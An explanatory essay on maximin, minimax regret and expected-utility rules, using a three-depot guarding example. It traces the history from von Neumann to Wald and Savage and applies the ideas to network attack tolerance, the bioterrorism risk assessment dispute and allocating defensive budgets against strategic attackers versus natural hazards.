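# Maximin and worst-case decisions when an adversary chooses what fails

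## The decision and the rules for making it

Maximin is a rule for choosing when the outcome depends on something the decision-maker does not control. The decision-maker works out the worst outcome each option could lead to and takes the option whose worst outcome is best. When the outcomes are losses, this means minimising the maximum loss, so the rule is also called minimax. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers have used it, and since the mid-twentieth century they have disagreed about when it is reasonable.

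The maximin rule seems most natural when an opponent picks what fails. A burglar looks for the window without a lock, so a householder who plans for the worst is planning for what the burglar intends to do. But people also apply the rule when nobody chooses what fails. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, describes it as one way for a health planner to choose between two treatments when the evidence leaves their effects uncertain. Expecting the worst needs a different justification there, because a disease has no intentions.

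### Options, states and losses

Suppose a defender owns three depots. To the defender, A is worth 60, B is worth 30 and C is worth 10. An adversary will make one attack, on one depot. The defender can assign a single guard to one depot, which fully protects that depot and does nothing for the other two.

The defender's options are the three postings. The states are the three places where the attack may fall; a state, in general, is a way the world may turn out that the decision-maker does not control. Each pairing of an option with a state produces a loss:

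| Option | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attack on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Guard B | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Guard C | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The table assumes that all the losses are in one unit and that the columns cover everything that could happen. Williams (1954), in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a RAND Corporation primer on game theory, warns that the method cannot handle dollars in one box and lives in another unless somebody knows the rate of exchange between them. Decision theory, as Manski points out, supposes that the decision-maker can list every possible state, and it does not address possibilities that nobody has thought of. If the defender had forgotten a fourth depot, no rule applied to this table would protect it.

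Common sense is enough to rule out keeping the guard at home, with losses of 60, 30 and 10, because every posting does at least as well in all three states and better in one. Decision theorists call such an option dominated and agree that nobody should take it. The three postings are harder to choose between. Each is the best of the three if the attack falls on the depot it protects, so none dominates another. The defender does not know where the attack will fall and so needs a further rule to choose a posting. The three rules below are the main candidates.

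### Three rules

L(a, s) is the loss from option a in state s. An option's guarantee is the largest value of L(a, s) across all states. Under maximin, the defender chooses the option with the smallest guarantee. The guarantee is 30 for guarding A and 60 for guarding B or C, so the defender guards A.

This answer uses very little of the table. The loss at C could be anything from 0 to 30, and the defender would still guard A with the same guarantee. Only the order of the losses affects the choice, so raising the loss at A from 60 to 6,000 would not change it either. The rule does not use probabilities, so a defender who thinks an attack on A has a one-in-a-thousand chance must still guard A, as long as that attack stays on the list of states. Ignoring probabilities is the oldest complaint against the rule, and it has some force whenever the defender knows something about the odds.

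The second rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a numerical score for how good an outcome is, and an option's expected utility is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the probability of each state. If the losses in the table already measure how bad each outcome is, utility is loss with a minus sign, so the defender minimises the expected loss, which is the sum of p(s) × L(a, s) over all states s.

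Say an analyst forecasts that the attack will fall on A with probability 0.2, on B with probability 0.5 and on C with probability 0.3. Then:

- guarding A has an expected loss of 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 18
- guarding B has an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 15
- guarding C has an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 27

So the defender should guard B. A quicker way to reach this answer is to compare the three depots' contributions to the expected loss without a guard, which are 12, 15 and 3. A guard removes one of these contributions, so the defender should guard the depot with the largest.

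The two rules now disagree. Guarding B instead of guarding A lowers the expected loss by 3 but raises the worst-case loss from 30 to 60. Whether that is worthwhile depends a lot on the forecast. If the analyst has put the chance of an attack on A five percentage points too low and on C five points too high, the true expected losses of guarding A and guarding B are equal. Any larger error of the same kind makes guarding A the better choice, and few forecasts of where an enemy will strike are accurate to within five points.

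The choice also depends on the losses. If utility is simply the negative of loss, a loss of 60 is exactly twice as bad as a loss of 30. A defender who could not carry on without depot A should assign a larger number to losing it, and if that number is above 75, expected utility also favours guarding A on the same forecast. So expected utility can provide some of the caution that people look for in maximin, if they are honest about how bad the bad outcomes are. The rules are still not equivalent, because only expected utility needs the forecast.

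Minimax regret, the third rule, does without probabilities but compares each loss with what the decision-maker could have achieved. The regret of an option in a state is its loss in that state minus the smallest loss any available option would have had there:

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest L(b, s) over all options b.

The decision-maker finds the largest regret in each row and chooses the row where it is smallest. Manski notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. The depot table is one of those cases. Every column contains a zero because the guard can always stop the attack by being in the right place, so each regret equals the corresponding loss. The two rules can choose different options when some state brings losses that no option can avoid.

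The figure of 15 for guarding B is right only if the probabilities stay the same when the guard moves. They may change if the attacker is strategic, meaning an opponent who considers the defence and then picks the target in order to do the most harm. An attacker who sees the guard at B goes to A, and the loss is 60. The forecast of 0.2 could summarise past attacks accurately and still be useless here, because the defender's decision has changed the probability being forecast.

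### Playing against an opponent

In game theory, the mathematics of decisions by several parties whose choices affect one another, a zero-sum game is one in which whatever one player gains the other loses. Williams gives the example of a poker hand between two people. If one wins $10, the other loses $10, and the results add up to zero. If the winner has to hand over a tenth of the pot for drinks, the results are $9 and minus $10, and the game is no longer zero-sum. The depots make a zero-sum game if every unit of the defender's loss is a unit of gain for the attacker. That is a strong assumption, and it would fail if the attacker wanted the particular goods in depot C and cared little about hurting the defender. Where the assumption holds, expecting the worst case is more than pessimism, because the attacker is trying to bring it about. Williams therefore has each player reason as though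 the enemy might be peeking over the player's shoulder, ready with the best reply to whatever the player picks.

A player can often do better than this by being unpredictable. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. In one of Williams's examples, two bombers fly together, one of them carrying the bomb, and an enemy fighter will attack one of the two. If attacked, the carrier has a 60 per cent chance of surviving in the exposed position and an 80 per cent chance in the protected position. If the fighter attacks the other aircraft, the carrier is safe. Always using the protected position guarantees an 80 per cent chance of survival. Suppose the crew instead draws lots so that the carrier takes the protected position two times in three. If the fighter attacks the protected position, the carrier survives with probability 2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 100, or about 87 per cent.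 If it attacks the exposed position, the probability is 2/3 × 100 + 1/3 × 60, which is the same. This holds even if the enemy knows the odds of the draw, as long as the crew keeps the result secret.

The same gap exists at the depots. A defender who must post the guard in plain view can guarantee a loss of no more than 30. If the attacker had to announce the target first, the defender would guard it and lose nothing. That difference leaves room for a defender to improve on the plain maximin choice by picking the depot to guard at random and keeping the result secret. This lowers only the average loss. On any night the guard is still in only one place, so a draw that ever leaves A unguarded also leaves a chance of losing 60.

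### From opponents to nature

The theory of maximin decisions began with parlour games. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) traces it to a 1928 paper in which the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a player must play to get the most favourable result. Von Neumann pictured the result of a two-person game as a number "being tugged at from two sides". One player tries to make the number large and the other tries to make it small, but each controls only one of the two choices that determine it.

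Von Neumann worked out what the first player could count on by supposing, against the rules of the game, that the second player knew the first player's choice. The second player would then give the reply that made the number smallest. So the first player should choose the option whose smallest number is largest. This rule is maximin, and in the depot example it means guarding A. A matching argument gives the second player a guarantee. The two guarantees may differ when each player makes a fixed choice, but the 1928 theorem shows that they are always equal when both players may use mixed strategies.

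The French mathematician Émile Borel wrote about such games in the early 1920s but didn't manage to prove the theorem, and in 1953 there was a dispute over whether he or von Neumann had founded the subject. Von Neumann's reasoning included an opponent from the start, which matters more for the rule itself. The imagined leak is worth guarding against because the opponent would use it. Kjeldsen records that critics have nevertheless found the solution too defensive.

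Abraham Wald took the rule into statistics, where there was no opponent. In Wald's theory, a statistician must act on incomplete data, for example by accepting or rejecting a batch of goods, and suffers a loss that depends on an unknown state of the world. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) dates the proposal to 1939. Wald did not want statistical methods to depend on prior probabilities, which are the probabilities assigned to the states before the data come in. He thought it reasonable for a statistician without them to minimise the maximum risk. Risk here means the loss in a given state, averaged over the samples that might turn up, so the statistician considers the worst case only for the state and not for the sample.

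Wald later recast the statistician's problem as a zero-sum game in which nature chooses the state. He did this in 1945, a year after von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their book on game theory. The mathematics carried over very well, but Wald knew that the opponent's motive did not. "We can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, he wrote in 1950, adding only that, since the statistician does not know nature's choice, it was "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if nature did. Giocoli calls this sort of defence timid, and it is hard to disagree, because uncertainty about nature's choice is not in itself a reason to plan for the most harmful state.

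Leonard Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald, reviewed Wald's theory in 1951. He described decisions in terms of acts, states and consequences, using the example of whether to carry an umbrella. He also replaced the plain loss with regret, the difference between what an act yields and the best that any act could have yielded in the same state. Savage called this difference "loss" in 1951, which still causes confusion; the name "regret" appeared in his 1954 book. He thought the minimax rule far too pessimistic when applied to plain losses, and by 1961 he was calling the whole minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

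None of this affected von Neumann's theorem, which is about players who want to win. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, distinguish games from problems in which the unknown is a state of nature. In a game, all the uncertainty comes from the other players' unknown decisions, and the theory reduces it by assuming that each player knows what the others want and that they will act to get it. A state of nature has no wants to reason from. Williams was less strict about the distinction, and thought it could be useful to treat nature as the second player even for people who do not believe it is trying to harm them. Williams says that game theory leads to conservative play when someone knows which states of nature are possible but has little idea how often each occurs.

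Maximin selects depot A, but whether the defender should follow it may depend on what causes the loss. If an attacker is watching the guard, posting the guard at A answers a threat that somebody is ready to carry out. Suppose instead that the three depots stand on a flood plain, with the same table of losses, and a river floods one of them. Maximin still selects A, but which depot floods does not depend on where the guard is. The defender then has to ask whether maximin is justified only against an adversary, or whether ignorance of the river is reason enough to follow it.

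## Finding out who chooses the failure and what they can see

Since the attacker and the river share one table of losses, the defender has to find out what causes the loss before choosing a rule. Four questions cover most of what matters:

- Does the cause of failure respond to the defence?
- Does it see the defence before acting?
- Does it value the targets as the defender does?
- What can it reach?

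Different answers can lead to different postings. Here is the loss to expect from each posting under five descriptions of the cause, with the depots still worth 60, 30 and 10:

| Cause of the loss | Guard A | Guard B | Guard C |
|---|---|---|---|
| River, equally likely to flood each depot | 13.3 on average | 23.3 on average | 30 on average |
| Attacker who sees the guard and shares the defender's values | 30 | 60 | 60 |
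| Attacker who cannot see the guard and always goes to A | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Attacker who sees the guard and prefers B, then C, then A | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Attacker who sees the guard and cannot get to A | 30 | 10 | 30 |

As long as an attack on A stays on the list of states, maximin selects A in every row. In the last two rows, that choice leaves the defender 20 worse off. In the river row, the better choice also depends on the odds. With the forecast of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 from the previous section, guarding B is better on average.

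### Whether the cause responds to the defence

Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, call an attacker stationary if the defender's actions do not change the probability of a hit on any target. They use "attacker" for accidents and natural disasters as well as for people. To check whether an attacker is stationary, the defender can imagine moving a guard from target A to target B and ask whether the chance of a hit on A would change.

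A human opponent can be stationary, like a saboteur who settled on depot B last year and will not reconsider, whatever the defender does. A natural cause can respond to the defender's choice without being strategic. For example, a flood wall at A may push water towards B, so the defender needs a new flood forecast for each place the wall could go. But there is no reason to expect the water to go wherever it would do the most damage, as a strategic attacker would.

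Past records can show whether an attacker responds to the defence only if the defence changed during the period they cover. Suppose the guard stood at A for ten years and every attack fell on B. The attacker may have been avoiding the guard, or may have wanted only B all along. Moving the guard to B would distinguish the two cases, but the defender could lose 60 by trying it.

Who chooses the failure also affects how much protecting a target is worth. Bier and Gutfraind use estimates of property losses from terrorism in ten American urban areas, which they treat as ten separate targets. New York accounts for $413 million of the $719 million total, and Chicago comes next with $115 million. If an attacker will strike the most valuable unprotected city, protecting New York cuts the loss from $413 million to $115 million, a saving of $298 million. If the attack hits one of the ten cities at random,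 the same protection saves a tenth of $413 million on average, or about $41 million.

The comparison reverses when the targets are nearly alike. Bier and Gutfraind also made up a set of ten assets whose values begin 719, 712 and 705. Protecting the first saves only 7 against a strategic attacker, who attacks the second instead, but about 72 on average against a random threat. So protection is not always most useful against a strategic attacker.

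### Random and targeted removal in networks

In those examples the total loss is the sum of the losses from each part. In a network, losing one component can cut off others, and the way components fail can matter even more. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), the physicists Albert, Jeong and Barabási removed nodes from networks either at random or in descending order of their number of links.

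They built two kinds of artificial network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one kind, most nodes had about the same number of links. The other was scale-free, with few links at most nodes and very many at a small number of hubs. The order of removal made little difference to the evenly linked network, which broke into small pieces once about 28 per cent of its nodes were gone. The scale-free network still had one large connected cluster after losing 45 per cent of its nodes at random, and no piece that had broken off contained more than 11 nodes. When the researchers removed the hubs first, it fell apart at about 18 per cent.

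In tests on real data, a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after losing the most connected 3 per cent of its nodes, and a sample of 325,729 web pages broke up after losing the most connected 6.7 per cent. Both survived high rates of random removal. Random removal nearly always hits one of the many nodes with few links, while an attacker who knows the network can target the hubs. Someone who tested a scale-free network only against random breakdowns would therefore have thought it very safe.

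The result for random failures also has limits. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues studied networks in which many nodes have only one link. In one that approximated the Internet's reported pattern of links, they found that if each node fails with probability one half, only about 25 per cent of the surviving nodes stay in the main cluster.

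A more serious objection is that the real Internet may have no such hubs to attack. *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) examined the routers of Abilene, the backbone of an American academic network. Its core was a sparse mesh of fast links between 11 cities. Routers with many links existed only at the edge, where they gathered traffic from local users, and losing one would cut off only those users. This is partly because a router can handle only so much traffic, so a router in the core has a few very fast links instead of many slow ones.

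Doyle and colleagues then compared two toy networks whose nodes had identical numbers of links. One had its hubs in the middle, and they modeled the other on Abilene. They deleted the most damaging routers one after another, up to about a fifth of the total. The network with central hubs was fragile, as Albert and colleagues would have predicted. The Abilene-like network kept much of its capacity, and its most damaging losses were core routers with few links, so a defender who protected the most connected routers would have protected the wrong ones. Doyle and colleagues argue that the Internet's real weakness is components that keep running after being hijacked, as happens with worms and denial-of-service attacks.

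This reply does not fully address the original experiment, because Doyle and colleagues wrote about routers, which are single machines. Each node on the map that Albert and colleagues used was an autonomous system, a whole network under one operator. But *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) argues that attacking an autonomous system is unrealistic, if it is possible at all. The 3 per cent figure is a weak forecast of how the Internet would fail under attack, although the difference between random and targeted removal is well established for networks with central hubs.

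Some researchers now specify how failures are chosen before they start. In *TANGCO*, Irsoy, Akoglu and Yagan (2026) trained a neural network to divide spare capacity among the nodes of power, road, air and Internet networks, so that one overload is less likely to cause others. They scored each division by its average result over random failures and noted that targeted removal would require a worst-case score instead. Their method beat the best of four simple rules in 40 of 45 tests on real networks, but those tests don't show how it would perform against an attacker who can see where the spare capacity went.

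### The dispute over the bioterrorism risk assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security produced a bioterrorism risk assessment that modeled attackers' decisions much as engineers model valve failures. It used an event tree, a diagram that divides each possible course of events into stages and gives every branch a probability. Nearly all of the tree's 18 stages represented decisions by the attackers or the government, and the last represented chance effects on the consequences. Experts supplied the probabilities of the attackers' decisions, and these probabilities stayed fixed whatever the government did.

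The National Research Council, which advised the government on science, published a review of the assessment in 2008. In a signed appendix, *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood called the use of fixed probabilities for an intelligent opponent "an untenable paradigm". Their main complaint holds even if the experts make no mistakes. A defence big enough to protect a whole country is too expensive to hide from taxpayers, and therefore from terrorists, who can change their plans after seeing it. Brown and colleagues would instead ask the experts what resources and abilities each side has, and how quickly various activities would use them up. The attacker's choice would then be an output of the analysis, calculated with a min-max-min model in which the government invests, the attacker makes the most damaging reply and the government limits the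 harm.

The Council concluded that the department should not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. It based this conclusion on the mathematical errors and needless complexity the reviewers had found, as well as on the argument about fixed probabilities.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the use of probabilities. They agreed that terrorists are intelligent and may adapt to defences, and suggested game theory as one additional tool. But they thought expected consequences were still "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They calculated these by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage if it does. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from natural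 hazards or engineered systems in this respect.

Brown and the risk analyst Tony Cox answered this claim in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), which describes an attacker who has read the defender's ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the two ranked most likely, because the defender may be ready for them, and the two ranked least likely, because they may not work. That leaves the one in the middle. The top two attacks now have a probability of zero because the defender's experts ranked them as most likely.

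Few attackers will get to read the ranking, but Brown and Cox give a better example that doesn't depend on a leak. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or from both to 200,000. On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should put everything into defending against B.

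Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes and the attacker uses B. With probability 0.4 the answer is no and the attacker tries A, which still has a 30 per cent chance. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 if the defender concentrates on B
- 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 if the defender covers both

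So covering both is better, even though the defender's original estimates of 30 and 60 per cent were accurate, because the attacker acts on information the defender does not have.

If the defender cannot tell what the attacker will be able to learn, Brown and Cox recommend minimising the largest expected loss over all the attack probabilities that fit the known facts. In their three cases, the attacker can learn nothing useful, can learn whether B would work, or can learn whether each plan would work and prefers A when both would. Across these cases, their figures imply an expected loss of up to 342,000 lives for a defender who concentrates on B and up to 144,000 for one who covers both. This rule is milder than plain maximin because it takes the worst case over probabilities but still averages over whether an attack succeeds.

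Ezell complained that Brown and Cox had only "repackaged" limitations that Ezell and colleagues had already pointed out. In a second reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox denied this. They added that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when terrorists know things the analysts do not.

Ezell and colleagues are right that a probability can express what an analyst knows about a person, just as it can for a river. But using one set of probabilities to compare several defences is a mistake, because each posting of the guard needs its own forecast. Brown and Cox accept that analysts could model the attacker's future information, for example with game trees. They rightly object to analyses that leave it out.

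### What the attacker can see

An attacker often sees part of the defence and misses the rest. Suppose the guard stands at A in plain view and the defender has moved most of the goods out of B, so that an attack there would lose the defender 5 instead of 30. An attacker who does not know about the move goes to B, and the defender loses 5. If the attacker knew, he would go to C and the defender would lose 10, so in this case the defender does better by keeping the move secret.

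Secrecy would make no difference if the hidden measure halved the loss at every depot, because the attacker would choose B whether or not they knew about the measure, and the loss would be 15 either way. Brown and colleagues make the same point about emergency plans. If the plans reduce the harm from every attack by the same percentage, keeping them secret does not change the attacker's choice, so the government may as well advertise them in the hope of deterring attackers. They suggest secrecy when a measure works much better against some attacks than others, but warn that its effect on a real attacker is extremely hard to predict.

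### What the attacker wants

When the attacker sees the defence and picks the best target left, Bier and Gutfraind prove that the defender should protect the most valuable assets. Their proof needs the two sides to rank the targets in the same order, though they need not agree on the exact values. This example shows what can happen when the rankings differ:

| Asset | Value to the defender | Value to the attacker |
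|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 10 |
| Z | 1 | 5 |

The defender can protect one asset and the attacker will destroy one. Under maximin, the defender protects X, because the loss can then be no more than 5. The attacker destroys Y, and the defender keeps assets worth 11. If the defender protects Y instead, the attacker destroys Z and the defender keeps assets worth 15. Protecting X is a mistake because the attacker hardly wants it, even though it is the defender's most valuable asset.

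The maximin guarantee still holds in this example, but the assumption that the attacker will go after whatever hurts the defender most is false. To take advantage of that, the defender has to know what the attacker wants. Suppose the attacker has the values in the table with probability q and otherwise values each target as the defender does. If the defender protects X, they lose 5 in either case. If they protect Y, they lose 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, an average of 10 − 9q. That is less than 5 only if q is above 5/9, so the defender should be at least 56 per cent sure that the attacker has the values in the table before leaving X open, and surer still if a loss of 10 would be more than twice as bad as a loss of 5.

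Bier and Gutfraind give a more realistic case with ten airports. The defender ranks them by departures and protects Chicago's O'Hare, which has 375,000 a year. The attacker prefers big cities and strikes Los Angeles, which has 248,000, as it would have with no defence. If the defender had protected Los Angeles, the attacker would have struck New York's LaGuardia, which has 166,000.

Guarding whatever the attacker wants most can also backfire. Suppose an attacker most wants the goods in depot C and, failing that, those in A. If neither depot is guarded, the attacker goes to C and the defender loses 10, but a guard at C sends the attacker to A, and the defender loses 60.

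### What the attacker can reach

In the last row of the table of depots, the attacker cannot reach A, perhaps because it is inside an army base. A guard at A is then wasted, and moving the guard to B lowers the loss from 30 to 10. What an attacker can reach is usually easier to investigate than what the attacker wants, because distances, equipment and skills leave evidence. This is one reason Brown and colleagues would rather ask experts about capabilities than about intentions.

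The attacker may also be able to hit more than one target. With two attacks, the defender loses 40 if the guard is at A, 70 if it is at B and 90 if it is at C, so A is still the best place for the guard against an attacker who values the targets as the defender does.

The attacker may also choose a target that belongs to somebody else. Suppose a neighbour's warehouse, worth 40 to the attacker, is within reach. With the guard at A, the best depot left is worth only 30, so the attacker goes to the warehouse and the defender loses nothing. A private owner might be satisfied with that, but a government responsible for both sites has only moved the damage. Bier and Gutfraind point out that some attacks, such as those with knives or cars, have so many possible targets that an attacker can always find a weak one. Spending on guards then achieves very little, and they suggest deterrence or a better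 emergency response instead.

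## Dividing protection when the attacker sees it

A guard can stand at only one depot, but a defender can divide money for locks, fences and alarms in any proportion. Suppose the budget is 40, and each unit spent at a depot reduces the damage an attack would do there by one unit, down to zero. The attacker sees how the defender has divided the budget, values the depots as the defender does, and hits the one where an attack would do the most damage. So the defender has to choose amounts x_A, x_B and x_C, adding up to no more than 40, that minimise the largest of 60 − x_A, 30 − x_B and 10 − x_C.

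### Lowering the worst target first

Before the defender spends anything, the attacker prefers A, where an attack does 60 units of damage. Spending on B or C would not change that, so the first units should all go to A until the damage there falls to 30, the same as at B. That takes 30 of the 40 units. If the defender spent the last 10 units on A alone, the attacker would go to B and still do 30. The defender has to lower both together, and 5 units on each bring them down to 25. The split is (35, 5, 0), and the remaining damages are (25, 25, 10).

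This is equalising, which means spreading protection so that an attack on any target worth attacking does the same damage. No other split has a better guarantee, because getting the worst case below 25 would require spending more than 35 on A and more than 5 on B, which exceeds the budget.

When there are many targets, finding the final level directly is quicker. Bringing every target down to some level *t* costs the sum of *v* − *t* over all targets with value *v* above *t*. This cost falls as *t* rises, so the defender can adjust *t* until the cost equals the budget. At *t* = 25 the cost is 35 + 5 = 40. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give the general formula for one kind of resource. If a unit of money removes *a* units of damage at a target, the defender spends (*v* − *t*)/*a* there, or nothing if *v* is below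 *t*.

Oddly, the formula can make the defender spend more on a target because protection works badly there. Suppose locks work only half as well at A as elsewhere. Spending the whole budget on A then lowers the damage there from 60 to 40, which is still more than an attack on B would do, so A gets 5 units more than before and B gets nothing. This would usually be a mistake against a river, but an attacker who sees the defence will choose A as long as an attack there does the most damage.

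C gets nothing at any budget up to 70, because until then the attacker can do more than 10 units of damage at A or B. Leaving C unprotected may invite an attack there, but that attack would do only 10 units of damage, and the defender has already accepted 25 from an attack on A or B.

Each extra unit of money also buys less protection as more targets tie for worst. The first 30 units each lower the worst case by 1, the next 40 by a half and the last 30 by a third. With ten depots worth 60 each, a budget of 40 would lower the worst case only from 60 to 56. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the defender is unsure what the attacker wants. As the number of locations grows, the defender can cut the chance of a successful attack at a reasonable cost only if the number of valuable targets stays limited.

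### The same budget against chance

If the threat is a river, the defender should use the forecast of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A unit of money then saves 0.2 on average at A, 0.5 at B and 0.3 at C. The defender should spend on B until it is fully protected, which takes 30 units, and put the remaining 10 into C. A depot's value matters here only because it limits how much can usefully be spent there, so C is fully protected and A gets nothing, even though C is the least valuable depot.

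A third method, which many organisations use, is to split the money in proportion to value. Here are the three splits together:

| Method | Split (A, B, C) | Remaining damage | Average on the forecast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalising | (35, 5, 0) | (25, 25, 10) | 20.5 | 25 |
| Best for the forecast | (0, 30, 10) | (60, 0, 0) | 12 | 60 |
| In proportion to value | (24, 12, 4) | (36, 18, 6) | 18 | 36 |

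Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) proved in *Nature plays with dice* that this contrast holds whenever each unit of money removes a fixed amount of damage. A defender facing chance should concentrate money on the sites where it has the highest impact, while a defender facing an opponent should spread it to lower the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither solution matches the proportional split, which lowers the damage at all three depots by 40 per cent and so leaves A as the worst target. The 16 units spent on B and C achieve nothing against the attacker, who would have ignored both depots even if they had no protection.

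The forecast split is fairly robust if the threat is a river. If the chance of a flood at C stays at 30 per cent, equalising does better on average only if the chance at A is above 34 per cent, and the forecast is 20. But the split is no use against an attacker who can see that A is unprotected. Bier, Cox and Azaiez give a similar case in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats* (2009). If the public knew that every American post office had anthrax sterilisers, an attacker might send the anthrax by private courier instead.

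The advice to concentrate protection against chance holds only if each unit of money spent at a site does the same amount of good. In practice, later units usually help less, as a fifth lock on a door does less than the first. A defender facing a river would then also spread the money, until the last unit prevented the same expected damage at every site that received any. So a spread-out budget does not show that the defender was planning for an opponent. A defender facing an opponent compares the damage that remains at each site, while one facing a river compares the expected damage that another unit would prevent there.

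Hiding the split would not improve the guarantee of 25. An attacker who knew nothing about it could toss a coin between A and B, which would do 45 units of damage on average without protection. A budget of 40 can lower that average by at most 20, to 25. Golany and colleagues prove in their 2012 paper that, when the defender can divide protection freely and the two sides' interests are opposed, the best guarantee equals what the attacker can secure without seeing the defence. A secret random posting does help when the defender has a single guard, who cannot be in two places.

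### Targets that should get less

Giving some places nothing is politically difficult. Bier describes a formula that the US Congress used to guarantee each state 0.75 per cent of certain terrorism preparedness grants, which distributed about 40 per cent of the money in equal shares regardless of risk. An official in a rural county of Washington state complained that the county had received equipment it would not use and that Seattle needed. A later programme for high-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year.

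The depot example shows roughly how much such a rule can increase the worst-case damage. If the defender must share 40 per cent of the budget equally, each depot gets 5.3 units. The defender should then give the other 24 units to A, where the remaining damage is 30.7. This worst case is nearly 6 higher than if the defender could divide the whole budget freely. Accepting some of this increase may be reasonable to win political support, which the defender may need to get any budget at all, but Bier cites evidence that the state minimum was larger than most minimums in other federal grant programmes.

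The previous section showed how a guard at depot C could send the attacker to A. Bier finds that the defender may even gain by removing protection from a minor target. In the model, an attack is less likely to succeed the more the defender spends on the target. The attacker multiplies the probability of success by the target's value to the attacker, and attacks the target with the larger product. Suppose the attacker values two targets equally, but the defender values the first at 10 and the second at 60. An attack on the second succeeds with probability 0.5. If protection has reduced the probability for the first to 0.4, the attacker chooses the second, and the defender's expected loss is 30. If the defender removes some locks from the first, raising its probability to 0.6, the attacker chooses the first, and the expected loss falls to 6.

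This could not happen if the attacker valued the targets as the defender does. The attacker would then choose the target with the largest expected loss, and lowering the loss at one target cannot raise that maximum. In Bier's model, the defender knows the attacker's preferences only as probabilities, so the chance of an attack on each target shifts gradually as protection changes. Bier favours one central defender over separate owners for the same reason.

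In the models so far, the attacker always attacks something. Wu and Amin (2018), in *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*, give the attacker a cost of attacking and the option not to attack. A facility is vulnerable if the harm from losing it is greater than that cost. If protection is cheap enough, the defender should secure every vulnerable facility just well enough that no attack is worthwhile. Above a certain price, the defender leaves at least one facility below that level, and an attack is certain.

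Suppose an attack on a depot costs the attacker the equivalent of 20. Getting A and B down to 20 takes 40 + 10 = 50 units. With a budget of 40, the attacker still attacks and the defender loses 25, but 10 more units would prevent the attack. If the defender can estimate the attacker's costs, the last few units are therefore worth much more than they seemed before. The possibility of deterrence also gives the defender a reason to show the defences. In Wu and Amin's model, an attacker who cannot see them still attacks with some probability even when protection is cheap.

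### Planning for what happens after the attack

In the min-max-min model of Brown and colleagues, the government acts both before and after the attack. For example, it might stockpile vaccines in full view of the attacker and distribute them once the attack happens.

A computer cannot solve this directly with standard methods, because it contains a minimum inside a maximum inside another minimum. Brown and colleagues turn it into a single minimisation in four steps:

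1. They fix the defence strategy for the moment. The last move is then a linear program, a problem of minimising a weighted sum subject to limits that are also weighted sums.
2. Every linear program with a solution has a partner, called its dual, which reaches the same best value from the other direction. They replace the last minimisation with its dual, which is a maximisation, and merge it with the attacker's maximisation.
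3. They take the dual of the merged problem, which turns it into a minimisation.
4. They let the defence strategy vary again. Both remaining choices are now minimisations, so they merge too.

The resulting problem is to find the smallest number Z such that, for every attack, the damage left after the emergency response is at most Z. Apart from the all-or-nothing choice of strategy, this has the same form as the depot problem.

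In their numerical example there are three possible attacks, and each would do 10 units of damage if the government did nothing. A budget of 3 can buy a strategy that lowers the damages to 6, 8 and 7. It also makes two emergency measures available, and the government can divide its effort between them:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage before the emergency response | 6 | 8 | 7 |
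| Reduction if all effort goes to the first measure | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reduction if all effort goes to the second measure | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Damage with half the effort on each | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Putting all the effort into the first measure would leave a worst case of 7, from attack 2. Putting it all into the second would also leave 7, from attack 3. Dividing the effort brings both attacks to 6.5, and no other use of the budget has a lower worst case in the model.

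The 6.5 is slightly too pessimistic if the government can identify the attack before it responds. It could then use the second measure against attack 2 and the first against attack 3, and the damage would be 6 in every case. The model excludes this option because it requires the same division of effort against all three attacks. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore gives an upper bound on the damage. They warn that the error can be serious, since nobody should commit to a particular vaccine before knowing which pathogen the attacker released. They would not convert all 18 stages of the official bioterrorism assessment in this way, because the errors could accumulate until the result was of little use.

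The example also shows that equal damages should not be the goal. With a budget of 5, the defender can buy a strategy that leaves 6 units of damage from each attack, or one that leaves 4, 3 and 5. The best emergency response lowers the second strategy's worst case to 3.5, so it is better even though its damages are unequal. Minimising the worst case equalises damages when the defender can divide protection finely. When protection comes in large packages, the defender should compare the packages' worst cases directly.

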